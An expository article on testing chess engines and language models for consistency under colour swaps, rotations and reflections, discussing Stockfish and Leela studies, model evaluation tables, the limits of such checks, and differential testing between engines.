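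Whether a position passes the check can depend on the exact search depth. At 20 plies, Stockfish gave +0.66 pawns for a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, but −2.17 instead of −0.66 after a colour swap. The same pair passed at 19 and 21 plies, and at every depth from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues searched each of 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes, and for each one they found a depth after which the mismatches stopped.

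Martin and colleagues traced much of the problem to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. It lists the legal moves by square, so swapping or reflecting a position changes their order. Plain alpha-beta search gives the same answer in any order, but Stockfish also uses shortcuts that depend on what it has already examined. They changed the code so that both positions in a pair produced corresponding moves in the same order. At ten plies, this removed the colour-swap difference in 95% of the random positions that had one and in 64% of those from Lichess. At 20 plies, it did so in only 10% and 5% respectively, though it reduced about half of the differences to less than 0.4 pawns.

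Martin and colleagues concluded that the mismatches were "a feature, not a bug". Forcing a symmetrical order would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. That is a good reason for its developers to leave the code alone, but the mismatches still matter to testers who use Stockfish to judge other players. In the Lichess positions, the median difference after a colour swap was 9 centipawns at 10 plies and 6 at 20, so a five-centipawn penalty for a single move may be mostly noise. Averaging over thousands of moves cancels out much of this noise.

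Engines of the same strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues set up two versions of Stockfish to play about evenly with their version of Leela. The first evaluated positions with a neural network and searched 81,000 positions per move. The second used an older, hand-written evaluation and needed 4.1 million. Swapping the colours changed the first version's evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of positions and the second version's in 0.2%. When the second version also searched only 81,000 positions per move, its evaluation changed that much in 1.0% of positions, so its extra search probably explains most of the difference.

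### Language models and rotated boards

In *Beyond Accuracy*, first posted in December 2025 and later revised, Hu and colleagues asked six language models to evaluate positions written as lines of text. They swapped the colours, reflected the board, rotated pawnless positions by 180 degrees, described the same position in ordinary words, and compared positions one move apart. Each test had 500 pairs.

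All six models usually gave a position a different evaluation after it was rotated. A pair counted as consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight, yet the share of consistent pairs ranged from only 1.6% for the worst model to 10.6% for the best. The models often seemed to misread the board. They refused to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. The reason given was usually that the position was illegal, and in 818 cases that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

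A half-turn usually puts White's king near the top of the board, where Black's normally stands, and the models had probably seen few games written that way. The positions were also odd because the experimenters made them by playing random moves and then removing the pawns. Almost half of the originals allowed castling, but none of the rotated versions did. To limit the effect of this difference, the experimenters kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated almost equally.

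The other tests were easier. In this table, accuracy is the average distance from Stockfish's evaluation, and inconsistency is the average mismatch on the four tests other than rotation. Both are in centipawns, and lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Inconsistency | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 90% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 74% |
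| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 56% |

The models rank in nearly the same order by accuracy and by consistency. This suggests that consistency can substitute for accuracy when evaluators differ a lot in quality, though a model that gives extreme numbers will do badly on both measures. The averages also exclude refusals and claims of forced checkmate. On the rotation check, GPT-5.1 had the worst average because it usually gave ordinary evaluations, so its failures counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average was four times better but covered only 48 of the 500 pairs.

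These models are about a year old, and five of the six answered without reasoning first. Newer models may do much better.

### Passing without knowing chess

A program that rates every position as equal passes all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks, because its evaluation stays at zero after a colour swap, a rotation, a forced move or any move it recommends. A program that got every game value backwards would also pass the colour-swap, rotation and forced-move checks. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that an engine can "fail consistently".

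Developers can even make an engine pass without improving its understanding of chess. Suppose an engine has an evaluation $E$, and its developers replace it with

$$G(p)=\frac{E(p)-E(p^*)}{2}$$

If $E$ gives +25 and −60 to a position and its swapped version, $G$ gives +42.5 and −42.5. $G$ passes the colour-swap check in every position, however bad $E$ is. Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

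These checks can be used alongside match results. A program that calls every position equal loses nearly all its games, so its results quickly show that it is weak. Leela's mismatches are interesting because its results had already shown that it was a very strong player.

Testers can also add checks that catch a program that gives every position the same evaluation. They can check finished games, where the right evaluation is known, so a program that evaluates checkmate as equal fails. They can also require each position's evaluation to match the best one the player to move can reach in one move, as they would when checking a complete table. If the program is wrong about a position's game value, one of these checks must fail somewhere in the tree of play from that position.

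In chess, that contradiction may be sixty plies away, among more positions than anyone can search. The argument also requires evaluations to match exactly at every step, but a test of real engines has to allow small changes because their estimates should become more certain as the game goes on. If the tester allows a change of 0.05 per ply, an evaluation can drift from a draw to a certain win in 20 plies without failing any check.

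A clean result is therefore limited evidence. None of the 400,000 colour swaps changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.75. If those positions were a fair sample of master middlegames, changes that large probably occur in fewer than one in 130,000 of them. Leela could still fail in more unusual positions, or make errors that affect both colours equally, which a colour swap can't detect.

### When a mismatch is an error

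An evaluation of 0.5 on Leela's scale is an estimate, more like a bet than a game value. If Leela gives 0.2 to a position and 0.6 to its mirror image, both may be reasonable bets on a draw or on a win. The mismatch doesn't show that Leela would misplay either position, so it seems harsh to call it an error.

But the two bets can't both be the best available, because the positions have the same value and averaging the evaluations would do better overall. If the evaluations are $a$ and $b$ and the true value is $v$, averaging them reduces the mean squared error by

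$$\frac{(a-v)^2+(b-v)^2}{2}-\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-v\right)^2=\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

The true value does not appear on the right-hand side. With evaluations of 0.2 and 0.6, the saving is 0.04 whether the position is won, drawn or lost. The tester can therefore measure part of an engine's error without knowing the right answer.

The formula also gives a reason to ignore small mismatches. A difference of 0.05 adds only about 0.0006 to the error, while a difference of 1 adds 0.25. Even a large reduction in error may not justify averaging in practice, since averaging takes twice as many evaluations and the engine might gain more from using that time to search deeper.

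Sometimes the tester knows which of the two evaluations to trust, because one includes a forced checkmate, which proves the value of both positions. Martin and colleagues found that Stockfish detected a forced checkmate in only one position of a pair in more than 3% of their random positions and 0.4% of those from Lichess.

### Comparing two engines

Another check is to give the same position to two engines and compare their answers, which software testers call differential testing. *Retromorphic Testing* (Yu, Mang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with metamorphic testing, which gives related inputs to a single program, and describes a bug that metamorphic testing can miss. A program that splits a signal into its frequencies contains a wrong constant, so it turns the input 1, 0, 1, 0 into 2, 1, 0, 0 instead of 2, 0, 2, 0. In a correct program, adding 1 to the first number in the input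 adds 1 to every number in the output. The faulty program does this too, so it passes the metamorphic test, but comparing its output with a correct program's reveals the bug.

Comparing engines would also catch one that scored every position as equal or reversed every value. The comparison works best for move counts, where two correct programs must give the same total. Evaluations are harder to compare because engines use different scales, and two engines may choose different moves that are both correct. A disagreement proves an error only if the two results can't both be true, for instance if one engine scores a position as won for White and the other scores it as won for Black. The tester can then give both engines more time on that position, or follow the disputed lines until a tablebase covers them.

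The method depends on the two engines making different mistakes. Suppose each misjudges 1% of positions. If their errors are independent, they disagree about roughly 2% of positions. If they share half their errors, they disagree about only 1%, so they look more reliable even though each still misjudges 1%. If they share all their errors, they never disagree.

Leading chess engines are not fully independent. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the Leela team provided billions of positions for training Stockfish's neural network. In a comparison of 137 engines on rebel13.nl, the engines' choices were more alike on average than those of independent engines would be, because many were versions of the same program. The colour-swap check needs only one engine, so shared training doesn't weaken it, but it can't detect a mistake the engine makes with both colours.

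Engines that search in very different ways can still miss the same idea. Stockfish and Leela both missed the win at first in versions of Plaskett's puzzle, so comparing their evaluations would not have revealed it. Leela found the checkmate once it was given the right first move. Its evaluation of the position after that move then contradicted its evaluation of the original position, because a position is worth at least as much to the player to move as any position they can reach in one move.

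A tester can look for such contradictions by playing a move that the engine rejected and having the engine evaluate the resulting position. The move can come from another engine, or from a person who plays much worse than either engine. If the engine then finds a forced checkmate for the player who made the move, its earlier, lower evaluation of the move was wrong.
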